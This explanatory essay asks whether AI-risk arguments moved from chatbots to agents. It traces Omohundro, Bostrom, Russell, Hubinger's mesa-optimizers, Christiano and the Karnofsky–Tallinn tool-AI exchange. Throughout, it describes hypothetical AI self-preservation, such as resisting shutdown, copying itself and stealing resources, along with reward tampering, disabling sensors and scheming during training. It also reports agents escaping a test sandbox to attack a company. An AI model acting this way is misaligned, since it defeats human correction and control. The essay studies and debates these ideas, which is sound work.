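# Did AI-risk arguments shift from language models to agents, or were they about agents all along?

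## What is the charge, and what do "tool", "oracle" and "agent" mean?

Some researchers and writers argue that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued this since the early 2000s, and *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known book-length version of the argument. In the basic scenario, a machine far more capable than people pursues a goal that its makers did not quite intend and harms people because they are in the way. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the AI that most people encountered was a chatbot, which answered questions and did nothing in between. It ran on a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text.

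In the simplest form of the dispute that followed, a critic says that chatbots have no goals, so the story about a machine pursuing the wrong goal does not apply to them. A proponent of the risk argument replies that the danger lies in agents, meaning systems that choose and carry out actions over many steps to bring about an outcome. The critic then accuses the proponent of moving the goalposts, which means replacing a claim that has met contrary evidence with another, without admitting the change. Proponents usually answer that the argument was about agents before language models existed, so nobody replaced anything. We can call this answer the continuity claim.

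### The objection and the replies to it

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, stated the objection plainly in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023). Large language models (LLMs) talk, he wrote, and they "only do it when you tell them to". Computers in science fiction think all the time, which lets them decide to act. A chatbot runs when a person types something and then stops, and leaving one running would cost a lot of money and probably just produce more text. Smith listed ways humanity might die out quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons, killer robots and mass suicide, and looked for a way a chatbot's output could lead to each. Every path he found depended on some human folly that was already dangerous. He argued that nobody sensible would let a chatbot's output launch a missile, that a model's instructions for making a weapon come from sources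 a determined reader could also find, and that cults can also talk people into destroying themselves.

Smith also discussed a scenario that Yudkowsky had partly sketched, in which AI systems steal from a bank, pose as a research group, get a laboratory to synthesise proteins and pay somebody to release the resulting bacterium. He answered that language models can't get into a banking system "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do". That exception matters more than he allowed, because companies have since trained language models to operate web browsers and run code. It is therefore unclear whether his argument was about language models in general or only about the chatbots of early 2023.

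The essay is weaker evidence of a retreat than its title suggests. Smith conceded that Yudkowsky would not call the products then on sale the superintelligences that will destroy us, and that a future general AI might kill everyone. His complaint was that the arrival of language models had convinced lots of people that such a day was close. Two readers replied that he was fighting a straw man. One wrote that basically nobody in the field thought language models would destroy the world, and that the models mattered as a milestone on the way to stronger systems. The other doubted that any serious safety thinker worried about the current generation of tools. If they were right, proponents had no earlier position to retreat from, but neither reader quoted anyone to show what people had said.

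A later exchange centred on reinforcement learning (RL), which is training that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a higher score. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* answered readers who had objected to an earlier essay, in which the blog's author explained why he no longer expected catastrophe. In that essay he recalled reading Bostrom around 2016 and being glad that technical people were working on the problem. He argued that language models would not turn into agents or into artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of human ability.

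Several commenters told him that RL would close the gap. One wrote that laboratories had so far applied it only to the easiest subjects, mathematics and code, and would extend it once the gains were clear. Another argued that strong enough RL selects for agency because agency is useful, as evolution did in humans. A third cited AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, and argued that an agent trained to maximise its return has a stake in what happens, even if the language model inside it has none.

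The author was not persuaded. AlphaZero could play itself a billion times with a clear winner at the end of each game, and he thought almost nothing in real life is like that. He expected "quasi-agents" for particular jobs. He cited measurements by METR, which tests how long a task AI agents can complete. Agents could then finish hour-long tasks about half the time, and did worse as tasks got messier. Later models can handle much longer tasks. He granted that results on messy tasks were improving too, but RL still sounded to him like a "magical invocation".

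It is easy to hear an accusation of goalpost-moving in that phrase, and I think it would be a mishearing.

 

When other readers brought up instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means such as resources and continued operation, the Deep Dish author said he had "no beef with it". He accepted that argument about agents but rejected the forecast that language models would become agents. A person can reject that forecast without thinking that anyone changed the subject.

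By the summer of 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader wrote to the philosopher Maarten Boudry that a year or so earlier AI "was just a chatbot" without goals, but that agents now pursued goals over short periods. Boudry agreed that such systems pursue assigned objectives and that this brings new risks. He denied that these objectives are like the goals of evolved creatures, which persist across situations and include staying alive. He saw no evidence that the attacking agent had resisted shutdown.

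Few critics state the full charge explicitly. Neither Smith nor the Deep Dish author mentions goalposts. The published essay that comes closest is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize. They wrote that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had been making their case since well before language models, failed to foresee them, and now answer each awkward finding by saying that their theory had always allowed for it. Barnett and colleagues left open whether the two men reinterpret their old claims or whether the claims were always vague enough to fit anything. Only reinterpretation would be moving the goalposts, because claims that vague would never need to change.

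The accusation that AI-risk arguments switched from language models to agents comes mostly from bloggers and commenters, who imply it more often than they state it. People on alignment researchers' forums do use the terms "goalposts" and "motte and bailey" (making a bold claim, then retreating to a modest one when challenged), but often in related disputes, such as whether OpenAI's GPT-4 already counted as general intelligence, or whether "AI could be dangerous" is standing in for "doom is likely". Some critics there make the reverse complaint, which grants that the arguments were about agents all along: proponents expected agents, got language models, and have kept a theory of agents that no longer fits.

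### Tool, oracle, agent

A tool AI computes and displays information or plans and leaves the acting to people. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term. According to LessWrong's reference page on tool AI, his example was Google Maps, which works out and displays a route for the user to drive. An oracle AI only answers questions, such as which route to the airport is fastest at eight with the bridge closed, and writers usually imagine it as highly capable. An agent told to "get me to the airport by nine" drives the car. It finds another road if one is closed, and keeps adjusting until it arrives or fails.

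A tool, an oracle and an agent could all use the same code to find the shortest path. They differ in who acts on the result and whether the system keeps working towards the outcome after something goes wrong. The labels therefore apply to whole systems as people use them. A chatbot resembles an oracle, though it is far less capable than the oracles early writers had in mind. The same language model becomes part of an agent when it is connected to a car's steering and brakes.

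People on both sides also use "agent" in narrower senses, which causes some of the disagreement. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives utility maximisation as one exact meaning of goal-directedness. A utility maximiser always does what maximises a particular utility function, given a set of beliefs. It picks the action *a* with the highest value of Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), where the sum runs over possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is how likely the system thinks each outcome is if it takes that action, and U(*o*) is how highly the outcome ranks. People are alarmed because, for many choices of U, such a system has reason to control anything that gives it leverage. A self-driving car that replans around a closed road is an agent in the broad sense but is nothing like a utility maximiser.

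The Deep Dish author wrote that an agent needs a standing reward signal, a persistent state, and some way of intervening in the world to close the gap between how things are and how it would like them to be. Today's models, he wrote, have frozen weights and fleeting instances instead. A language model that can use a browser and keep notes between sessions has the means of intervening and a little persistence, but it would still fail his test. At the other extreme, some philosophers reject the critic's opening premise. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, mentions work by Cappelen and Dever arguing that current language models are already full cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions. So whether "chatbots are not agents" is true depends on what the speaker means by "agent". This report uses the word below in the broad sense of something that acts over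 many steps to bring about an outcome.

### How a text predictor becomes an agent

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of mostly human text. The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over a vast number of tokens. The penalty doesn't measure events in the world, and this is the main technical basis for the claim that language models have no goals. But the text is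 full of people with goals, and a good predictor learns to continue their speeches and plans. Boudry, who doubts most of the risk argument, thinks a system could pick up an imitation of self-preservation from human writing, and that nobody could distinguish it from the real thing from outside.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns the predictor into an assistant. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a second network learns to predict their ratings so that it can score new answers. The language model then produces answers, and each update adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. An episode is ordinarily a single reply, and the score reflects how people rate that reply, regardless of what happens afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* dates RLHF and chatbots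 to 2022, so the systems available to Smith were trained this way. The Deep Dish author described RLHF as a thin layer over a mass of text prediction.

RL with verifiable rewards replaces the human rating with a check that a program can run. The model solves a mathematics problem and the program compares its final answer with the known one, or the model writes code and the program runs the tests. The model may take hundreds of intermediate steps that no person looks at, and a success strengthens all of them, including any trick that passes the tests without solving the problem. The method is now used well beyond mathematics. According to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a supply chain of companies builds practice environments in which models learn to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. The essay is sceptical about where this leads, arguing that if laboratories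 were close to a system that learns on the job as people do, they would not need to train in such skills beforehand. The method matters to the present dispute because the score depends on whether a long series of steps produced a result. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten have argued that this changes what kind of system the models are, and one says that current AIs are no longer language models.

The last ingredient is an ordinary program that gives the model an instruction, such as "get this parcel to the airport by nine", and a list of tools, such as a map, a traffic feed and a way to send commands to the vehicle. If the model's text contains a request in the agreed format, the program carries it out, adds the result to the transcript, and calls the model again with the updated transcript. This loop ends when the model produces a message that the job is finished or when the program reaches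 a limit. Each call to the model is the same kind of operation as a chatbot's reply, and the system persists at the task because the program keeps calling the model.

Part of this sort of agent's goal is in its instruction, which anyone can read and change for the next run. Another part may be in its weights, as habits that training has strengthened and that no instruction mentions. Proponents who say "agents are dangerous" are usually worried about these habits, while critics who reply that the agent only does what the prompt tells it are talking about the instruction.

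### Three questions for judging the charge

We can check whether proponents moved the goalposts by looking at who said what and when, if the question is specific enough. Three tests will answer most of it.

1. Was agency a stated premise of the argument before critics pressed the objection?
2. Did the same person earlier assert danger for systems like chatbots, and later drop the assertion?
3. If a claim changed, did the person admit it?

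An agent in an argument can be a premise or only an example. Many older texts feature a robot or a reward-seeking program. A defender can say that these only illustrated a general point about powerful AI, while a critic can say that the point depends on them. To tell which is right, we can remove the agent from the text and check whether the conclusion still follows. A passage from 2014 is also better evidence of what people meant then than a 2024 statement that "we always meant agents". Smith and others pressed the objection from 2023, after ChatGPT, so anything written before 2020 safely predates it.

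An early premise about agents does not by itself show that a writer never shifted, because the same writer could later have said that language models were dangerous too, for instance amid the public warnings of 2023. That claim may mean that a chatbot is dangerous as it stands, that a larger one would develop its own goals from text prediction and RLHF alone, or that somebody will build an agent out of language models. Only someone who held one of the first two views and later dropped it has retreated. Some people did hold the second view. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, wrote *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* largely against the idea that models which nobody trains to achieve goals will end up scheming, that is, behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later. He called the arguments for it prominent but judged that they provide roughly no evidence.

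This test has to be applied to individuals. Suppose one researcher warned in 2022 that a large enough language model would scheme, and a different one wrote in 2024 that agents are the problem. A reader who treats them as a single movement will see a retreat, though neither has changed their mind. Barnett and colleagues, writing as critics, found no standard argument or single text that unifies the AI safety community, so they chose to answer two named authors. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* likewise concerns a dispute with three named people, Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, over whether GPT-4's grasp of human wishes should have changed anyone's mind about how hard it is to give an AI the right values. Critics should also be assessed individually. Smith said in 2023 that chatbots do nothing until someone tells them to, and Boudry in 2026 accepts that agents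 pursue goals but denies that the goals include survival. Together these can look like one camp retreating to a weaker claim, but they are the opinions of two different people.

People should change their minds when the evidence changes, and doing so openly is no offence. In the exchange above, the Deep Dish author told his readers that he had changed his mind about one part of his argument and had probably moved slightly closer to the camp he had left. Silence is harder to judge, since a writer who stops repeating a claim may have dropped it or may only have moved on to another subject. In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 uses Ptolemaic astronomy to help tell an honest revision from a dodge. Ptolemaic astronomers kept the Earth at the centre of the universe by adding epicycles, small circles in the planets' paths. These additions explained what observers had already seen but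 predicted nothing new. We can apply the same test to a proponent who turned to agents after 2023 by checking whether the new version of the argument predicted what agents would do.

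## Did writers before 2020 place the danger in agents?

Writers before 2020 who described a machine killing people or taking over did place the danger in agents, and some of them defined the machine as an agent. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. In the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) first defined an intelligent system as one "attempting to accomplish some goal by taking actions in the world". That is an agent in the broad sense, so the conclusions he went on to draw apply to agents.

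Omohundro's example was a robot that plays chess. If somebody turns it off, it plays no more games, so being turned off is a terrible outcome by its own scoring. He told his audience that unless its designers took great care, such a robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

Omohundro also expected such systems to become more like utility maximisers over time, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles, burning fuel without ever ending up better off by their own standards. A system that can rewrite its own software would look for weaknesses like this and remove them. He expected it to end up with an explicit utility function, which it would protect from change.

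The argument depends on the chess robot having a goal, because without one the off switch wouldn't interfere with anything. But Omohundro applied the argument very widely, which makes the continuity claim harder to defend. He expected these drives in sufficiently advanced "AI systems of any design", and he told the Memphis audience that it made no difference whether the builders used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He never allowed in the talk for a powerful system that has no goals. So a critic who pointed in 2023 to a capable chatbot without evident goals was contradicting something Omohundro had said, even if the inference from goals to drives still holds.

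Before language models were famous, at least one critic also took Omohundro's argument to be about systems with goals. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University blog, summarises his claim as saying that AIs of the kind we already have are "goal seeking systems", for which the goal will always justify the means. The post calls this a fantasy.

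Yudkowsky (2006) had separated ability from motive two years before the Memphis talk, in a draft of his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which was published in 2008. In it he describes the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy", in which someone reasons that because a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, without asking whether the superintelligence would want to make any. One of his examples is the crudest argument for AI doom, that a powerful enough AI could wipe out humanity and so we shouldn't build AI. That argument leaves out the assumption that the AI would decide to do it.

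Yudkowsky then introduced a more general term, "optimization process", for a system that "hits small targets in large search spaces to produce coherent real-world effects". He imagined a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will get there. If the friend lived across town, they would take different turns to the same airport.

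The category of optimisation processes is wider than "agent", since it includes natural selection, which has no mind and makes no plans. Whether it includes a language model is debatable. A good predictor does hit a small target, because very few strings of words make a sensible paragraph, but it may produce only that paragraph and no particular effect on the world. Yudkowsky also told readers not to generalise about all possible AIs, which is nearly the opposite of Omohundro's approach. Yudkowsky thought the task was to pick out one optimisation process whose effects would be good.

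Yudkowsky was still putting the argument in terms of goals and means a decade later. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) published his answers to theses that Yudkowsky had challenged him to deny. The first included the claim that "consequentialist means-end reasoning" can serve any freely chosen end, and the second was instrumental convergence. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but he said the rest of the first thesis had too much jargon for him to be sure about it.

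### The instrumental convergence argument, step by step

The standard statement comes from Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. He defended two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence might care only about calculating the decimals of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis then says what such a machine would probably do, whatever its final goal. His discussion of self-preservation starts with an agent that has "some final goal that extends some way into the future". We can set out the whole argument like this, writing G for the event that the goal is achieved and M for some means, such as still being switched on:

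1. The system has a final goal. It ranks the ways the future could go and chooses actions by that ranking.
2. It is good at working out which actions lead to which futures.
3. The same few means help with many different goals in many situations. P(G | M) is higher than P(G | not M) whether the goal is digits of pi or paperclips.
4. A capable system will therefore often have reason to stay in operation, keep its present goal, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources.
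5. People can switch the system off or change its goal, and they use resources and are made of them. Pursuing those means can therefore bring the system into conflict with people.
6. If the system is strong enough to win and expects to gain by winning, people lose.

Step 1 fails if the system has no goals. Step 3 remains true, since electricity and money are useful for nearly everything, but there is no goal G to put into the formula. Suppose Omohundro's chess robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if somebody turns it off. If resisting works one time in a hundred, it yields ten wins on average, while giving in yields none. This gives the robot a reason to resist only because it ranks futures by how many games it wins. The penalty that a language model gets in pretraining doesn't by itself supply a goal, because the network need not rank futures by that penalty.

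The argument also applies only weakly to a system whose goal concerns only its current reply, because that system gains nothing from surviving past the reply. But a maximiser with a modest goal can still be dangerous. Bostrom imagined one that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check the count again and again, as long as it doesn't have to give up anything it values more.

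Bostrom qualified the later steps too. An agent without easy ways of getting resources may find expansion not worth the effort, and an agent with rivals of similar power may have nowhere to expand. His strongest conclusions were about a superintelligence that nobody can oppose. He was also less sure than Omohundro that a capable system would remove all its inconsistencies, because an agent that never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit its beliefs loses little by leaving them alone.

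Neither of Nick Bostrom's two theses, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, implies that any given AI will have a final goal. He assumed the AI was an agent and reasoned about what it would do. When he discussed how people might predict a superintelligence's goals, he mentioned programmers who successfully build in the goal they chose and digital copies of human brains that keep the original's motives, but he did not mention training on data.

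Chapter 7 of *Superintelligence* has the same title as the paper and restates both theses for a wider audience. At least one commentator noticed at the time that Bostrom was supposing the goals. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) notes that Bostrom seems never to define a final goal, and takes it to mean a goal to which everything else the agent does is tailored. It reads Bostrom as supposing that a superintelligence "could be" programmed to have stable and overwhelming goals of that kind, and stresses those two words. *Superintelligence* also discusses systems that only answer questions, so Bostrom knew that agents were not the only design.

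### Reinforcement learning was already the example

Some writers described reward-maximising agents long before anyone trained a chatbot with human ratings. Omohundro discussed "wireheading", a term from experiments in which rats with wires in their pleasure centres pressed a lever and ignored food. In his example, a chess robot records its wins in a register. If its utility function rewards only a higher number in that register, the robot can raise the number without playing chess. He thought designers could avoid the problem by defining utility in terms of what they wanted to happen in the world.

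That remedy is not available to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step, AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every program that could have produced everything it has received so far, and gives a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler explanations count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, *r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ, from the present step *k* to a final step *m*. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs.

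AIXI receives its reward as an input and ranks possible futures by that input alone. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued that such a reward-maximiser would tamper with its own inputs if it could. Others added that it would then have reason to stop people from repairing the input channel. Bostrom described reinforcement learning in similar terms in *Superintelligence*, and Turner has since criticised that account. AIXI maximises reward by definition, whereas RL uses rewards to shape a network, which may or may not end up seeking reward.

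*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought AI risk to ordinary machine-learning researchers. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then at Google, later helped found Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. The paper sets superintelligence aside as needlessly speculative and concentrates on accidents, such as those an imaginary office-cleaning robot might cause. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its cameras.

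Amodei and colleagues gave three reasons why such accidents would matter more in future: the promise of reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and greater autonomy. On autonomy, they wrote that systems that only output a recommendation, such as speech systems, typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", while systems that directly control something like an industrial process can do harm that people can't necessarily correct. This is the best single piece of evidence for the continuity claim, because it placed the greater danger in systems that act more than six years before ChatGPT.

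The remedies that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers for side effects also assume a system that acts. One is to penalise a robot by the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state of its surroundings, *s*ᵢ, and their state at the start, *s*₀. The paper notes that a robot with this penalty would resist every change, including changes that other people made. Another is to penalise "empowerment", a measure of how precisely an agent's actions control what happens next. But a button that cuts the power to a million houses gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone.

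"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) also describes problems that don't need an agent. For example, a system may make bad decisions without warning when its inputs differ from its training data, and this can happen to a program that only classifies images. The paper states that safety problems can exist without reinforcement learning or autonomy, which it treats as amplifiers.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, mainly criticized the premise about goals. By the usual definition, he wrote, machines are intelligent to the extent that "their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives". He thought this definition was a foundational mistake in the field, because people can't write down an objective that is safe to pursue without limit. A robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because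 it can't fetch coffee once it is off. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to let people correct them.

Russell also discussed the software that selects what people see on social media. He argued that if its objective is clicks, it can do well by changing its users into people whose clicks are easier to predict. The software only displays things, as a tool does, but it does so over many steps and adjusts to the results, so it counts as an agent in the broad sense.

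### How training could produce a goal that nobody chose

Most of these writers imagined a goal or reward that somebody had specified, perhaps badly. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked whether a system could acquire a goal that nobody had given it. They started with the difference between what a thing is designed for and what it tries to do. People design bottle caps to keep water in, but the caps aren't trying to do anything. Likewise, engineers train an image classifier to make few errors, but the finished classifier generally isn't searching for ways to make fewer.

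Training could give a network a goal that its programmers never wrote. The training procedure searches for settings of the network's weights that score well. On some tasks, a high-scoring network might itself run a search, for instance by predicting where several plans would lead and choosing the best. That search needs a standard for "best", which would be whatever the training procedure happened to find that produced good results in training.

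Hubinger and colleagues called a network of this kind a "mesa-optimizer" (from a Greek word for "below") and its standard the "mesa-objective". In one of their examples, an agent in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door is red during training, so an agent that pursues doors and an agent that pursues red things get identical scores. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the second agent will skilfully go to the red objects instead. They called the gap between the training objective and the learned one the "inner alignment" problem. In the worst case, the network is scheming, meaning that it understands the training objective but satisfies it only as a means to something else.

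They also offered evolution as an analogy, but warned against relying on it too heavily. Natural selection "scored" our ancestors on how many descendants they left. It produced brains that can plan, but people often plan not to have children.

The paper matters to the present dispute because it doesn't limit the danger to systems built as agents. Its examples of learned planning come from RL, but Hubinger and colleagues wrote in a footnote that optimisation might "in principle take place in any sufficiently expressive learned system". On that view, a network trained only to predict could contain a planner. They cautioned that whether a trained system pursues a goal at all is "non-trivial", that the conditions which produce mesa-optimizers were very poorly understood, and that many learned systems would have no mesa-objective. They also acknowledged assuming, without having shown, that internal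 search is enough to give a system a coherent objective.

This changes the status of step 1 in the six-step argument. Bostrom assumed a goal, while Hubinger and colleagues described how one might arise. Anyone who relies on their account needs evidence that this happens in real networks, which Omohundro's definition can't provide.

### Accounts that do not need a goal-driven machine

In March 2019, Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems* who was by then working at OpenAI, published a different picture in *What failure looks like*. Christiano (2019) began by rejecting the usual image of a powerful, malicious system that takes its creators by surprise. In the first half of the essay, harm comes from a growing gap between what people can measure and what they care about. For example, it is easier to persuade Bob to vote for Alice than to help him work out whether he should, because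 anyone can count the votes. Machine learning makes people much better at tasks whose results they can measure. Police forces come to reduce reported crime by hiding information, and companies make profits by manipulating customers. People fix each problem as they notice it, until the fixes become too complicated for them to work out. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

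The early part of the decline in this story could happen without AI agents. A company could use a model to predict which advertisement will sell most and leave its staff to place it. The model would be a tool AI, but the company would still drift towards whatever raises its sales figures. One of Christiano's own methods for winning Bob's vote is similar: building a good model of Bob's behaviour, then searching for something that will sway him.

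The later part of the scenario is less clear. *What failure looks like* says that attempts to fix the problem then run up against "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". Some of these optimisers could be companies and government departments where people still make the decisions, but it is hard to see how they could surpass human reasoning by so much unless machines did much of the acting. The scenario therefore probably involves many agents by the end, though no single one is responsible for the failure.

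In the second half of the essay, training happens to produce systems that seek influence. They score well because doing well in training helps them gain influence, and rewarding them for seeming nice only teaches them to seem nice. Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often this would happen. This half resembles the account by Hubinger and colleagues, and Christiano saw the risk of extinction here. In the discussion under the essay, he wrote that you should "only be concerned about your AI killing everyone because of inner alignment". He thought that developers who only had trouble specifying goals could probably still build systems that avoid killing people. The first half is therefore an exception to "it was always about agents", but it concerns losing control of society, and Christiano did not offer it as a way for AI to kill everyone.

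Another commenter listed dangers that the essay had missed. In one, people use AI for propaganda so effective that it leaves everybody more or less insane. In another, groups settle space with the help of their AIs, and some build terrible societies there. Neither requires a machine with its own aims, and Christiano classed both as separate from the problem he was describing. Surveys of the field were broader. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, which first appeared in 2018, found that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI capability.

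### Is "always" justified?

The argument about takeover and extinction was about agents before 2020, at least as Omohundro, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell made it. All four derived the danger from a system steering towards some outcome, and none of their arguments works without such a system. Critics who say that proponents added agents to this argument after ChatGPT are wrong about the dates.

Saying that AI-risk arguments were "always" about agents is too strong, given Christiano's first half and the dangers of people misusing AI. It can also wrongly suggest that writers generally divided AI into two kinds and warned about one of them. Amodei and colleagues did roughly that, but more often writers assumed that advanced AI would be an agent. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the same period, defines AI as machines "designed with the ability to pursue tasks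 or goals". The engineer Eric Drexler remarked in 2019 that the literature typically assumed a utility-directed agent. This assumption includes a forecast about what people will build, and language models can be evidence against that forecast without affecting the argument about agents.

The supposed origin of the goals did change over these years, from programmers who specify them to training that produces them by accident. Today's claim that a model's dangerous goals would come out of its training relies on Hubinger and colleagues, and has little support in Bostrom's 2012 paper. ChatGPT didn't prompt this change. Hubinger and colleagues published their definitions in June 2019, more than three years before its release, and researchers had already been discussing the possibility under the name "optimization daemons."

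## What did they say about AI that only answers questions?

In the spring of 2011, Holden Karnofsky was trying to find out whether the Singularity Institute, the charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was doing anything useful. He telephoned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who thought it was, and they kept arguing by email until late June. They published the exchange as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Much of it concerns whether a very capable AI could just tell people what it has worked out and leave the rest to them, a question critics raised again after ChatGPT came out.

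Dario Amodei, who later co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", was also on the call. He doubted that the institute's categories of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply to the AI that people ended up building.

Karnofsky started from the idea that a computer able to calculate the consequences of different actions could report the results instead of acting on them. Tallinn first worried that the calculation itself could be dangerous, because a powerful enough program might convert the whole planet into computing hardware to find or check its answer. He later made this a test for anyone who believes they have designed a safe oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The designer has to ask the oracle a very hard question, such as whether P equals NP (a famous unsolved problem in computer science), and then explain what guarantees that its work on the answer has no harmful side effects.

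Tallinn also worried about what somebody might attach to the oracle. He imagined a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the oracle about which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends that data. The oracle only answers questions, but together with the master program it makes an agent.

Karnofsky, who coined the term "tool AI", agreed with part of this. He wrote that a program that only made predictions would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take control of the world than about somebody connecting it to a runaway program. He thought the danger would come from greedy or malicious users, and that the tool would be safe with well-meaning users who let other people check them.

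### A program that reports its best plan

On 18 May Karnofsky sent Tallinn some pseudocode, which is a sketch of a program for people to read. He called the imaginary system the "Google Maps AGI". In simpler notation it comes to this:

```
1   goal = interpret(request)
2   for each plan in all_plans:
3       outcome = predict(plan, data)
4       score = rate(outcome, goal)
5       if score is the highest so far, keep plan as best_plan
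6   report(best_plan)
```

Suppose somebody asks for the fastest way to the airport. Line 1 turns the request into a scoring rule, such as minus the trip time in minutes. Line 2 picks a first plan, the motorway. Line 3 predicts from the stored data that the motorway will take 40 minutes, line 4 scores it −40, and line 5 keeps it because there is nothing better yet. The ring road takes 35 minutes and scores −35, so it replaces the motorway. The route through the centre scores −50, so the program drops it. Line 6 shows the user the ring road and what to expect on the way.

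If we change `report` to `execute` in line 6 and leave lines 1 to 5 unchanged, the car takes the ring road. The altered program would still carry out only one plan. To cope with a closed road, it would have to refresh its data and start again from line 2. Adding another loop around the whole program to do this would give us roughly Tallinn's master program. Tallinn asked whether adding such a loop would be "rather trivial". Karnofsky answered that it probably would, though a program that could only send data might achieve less than a well-funded person with a body.

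Karnofsky asked which of the functions Tallinn was afraid of, and Tallinn chose `predict`. Karnofsky couldn't see why, since he thought of it as a formula that turns a plan and some data into a forecast. He added that people also imagine what an action would lead to without performing it. Tallinn replied that they had defined the system as a general intelligence, so this innocent-looking function had to contain one, and every potential problem with general intelligence was now hidden inside it.

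Tallinn and Karnofsky never settled this. At the end of June, Tallinn wrote that he took Karnofsky to believe that the first general AI would be a tool of this kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to make a different kind of AI. He put the chance of all three being true at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky said he would have worded his position differently but that the summary was close enough.

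### The 2012 critique

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long post on the forum LessWrong explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. One step in the institute's argument, as he summarised it, was that a future general AI will probably have a utility function and try to maximise it. His second objection was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

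Google Maps considers several routes, scores them by things like distance and traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky pointed out that the program has no reason to trick anybody, because it isn't trying to maximise anything in the world. He thought nearly all software could work this way. IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the year before, could have displayed its leading answers with a score beside each, instead of speaking one.

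Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was either a hostile agent locked in a box or an agent carefully built to have the goal of answering helpfully. In his view, a tool has no goals, so there is no need to confine it. It may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong plan first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception from it.

He also addressed the objection that a tool would have to gather data, which is a kind of action. His tool treats its existing data as fixed. If more data would help, it can report that and describe how it would collect them, and people can decide whether to collect them.

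He was especially bothered that there was "practically no public content" arguing that general AI would have to be an agent. He had followed up the references people gave him. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of the institute, briefly considered an AI that only answers questions in an introductory paper. They cited a paper on the dangers of such "oracles", but the cited paper seemed to him to assume that an oracle is an agent in a box. Omohundro's paper on basic drives made being an agent part of its definition of AI.

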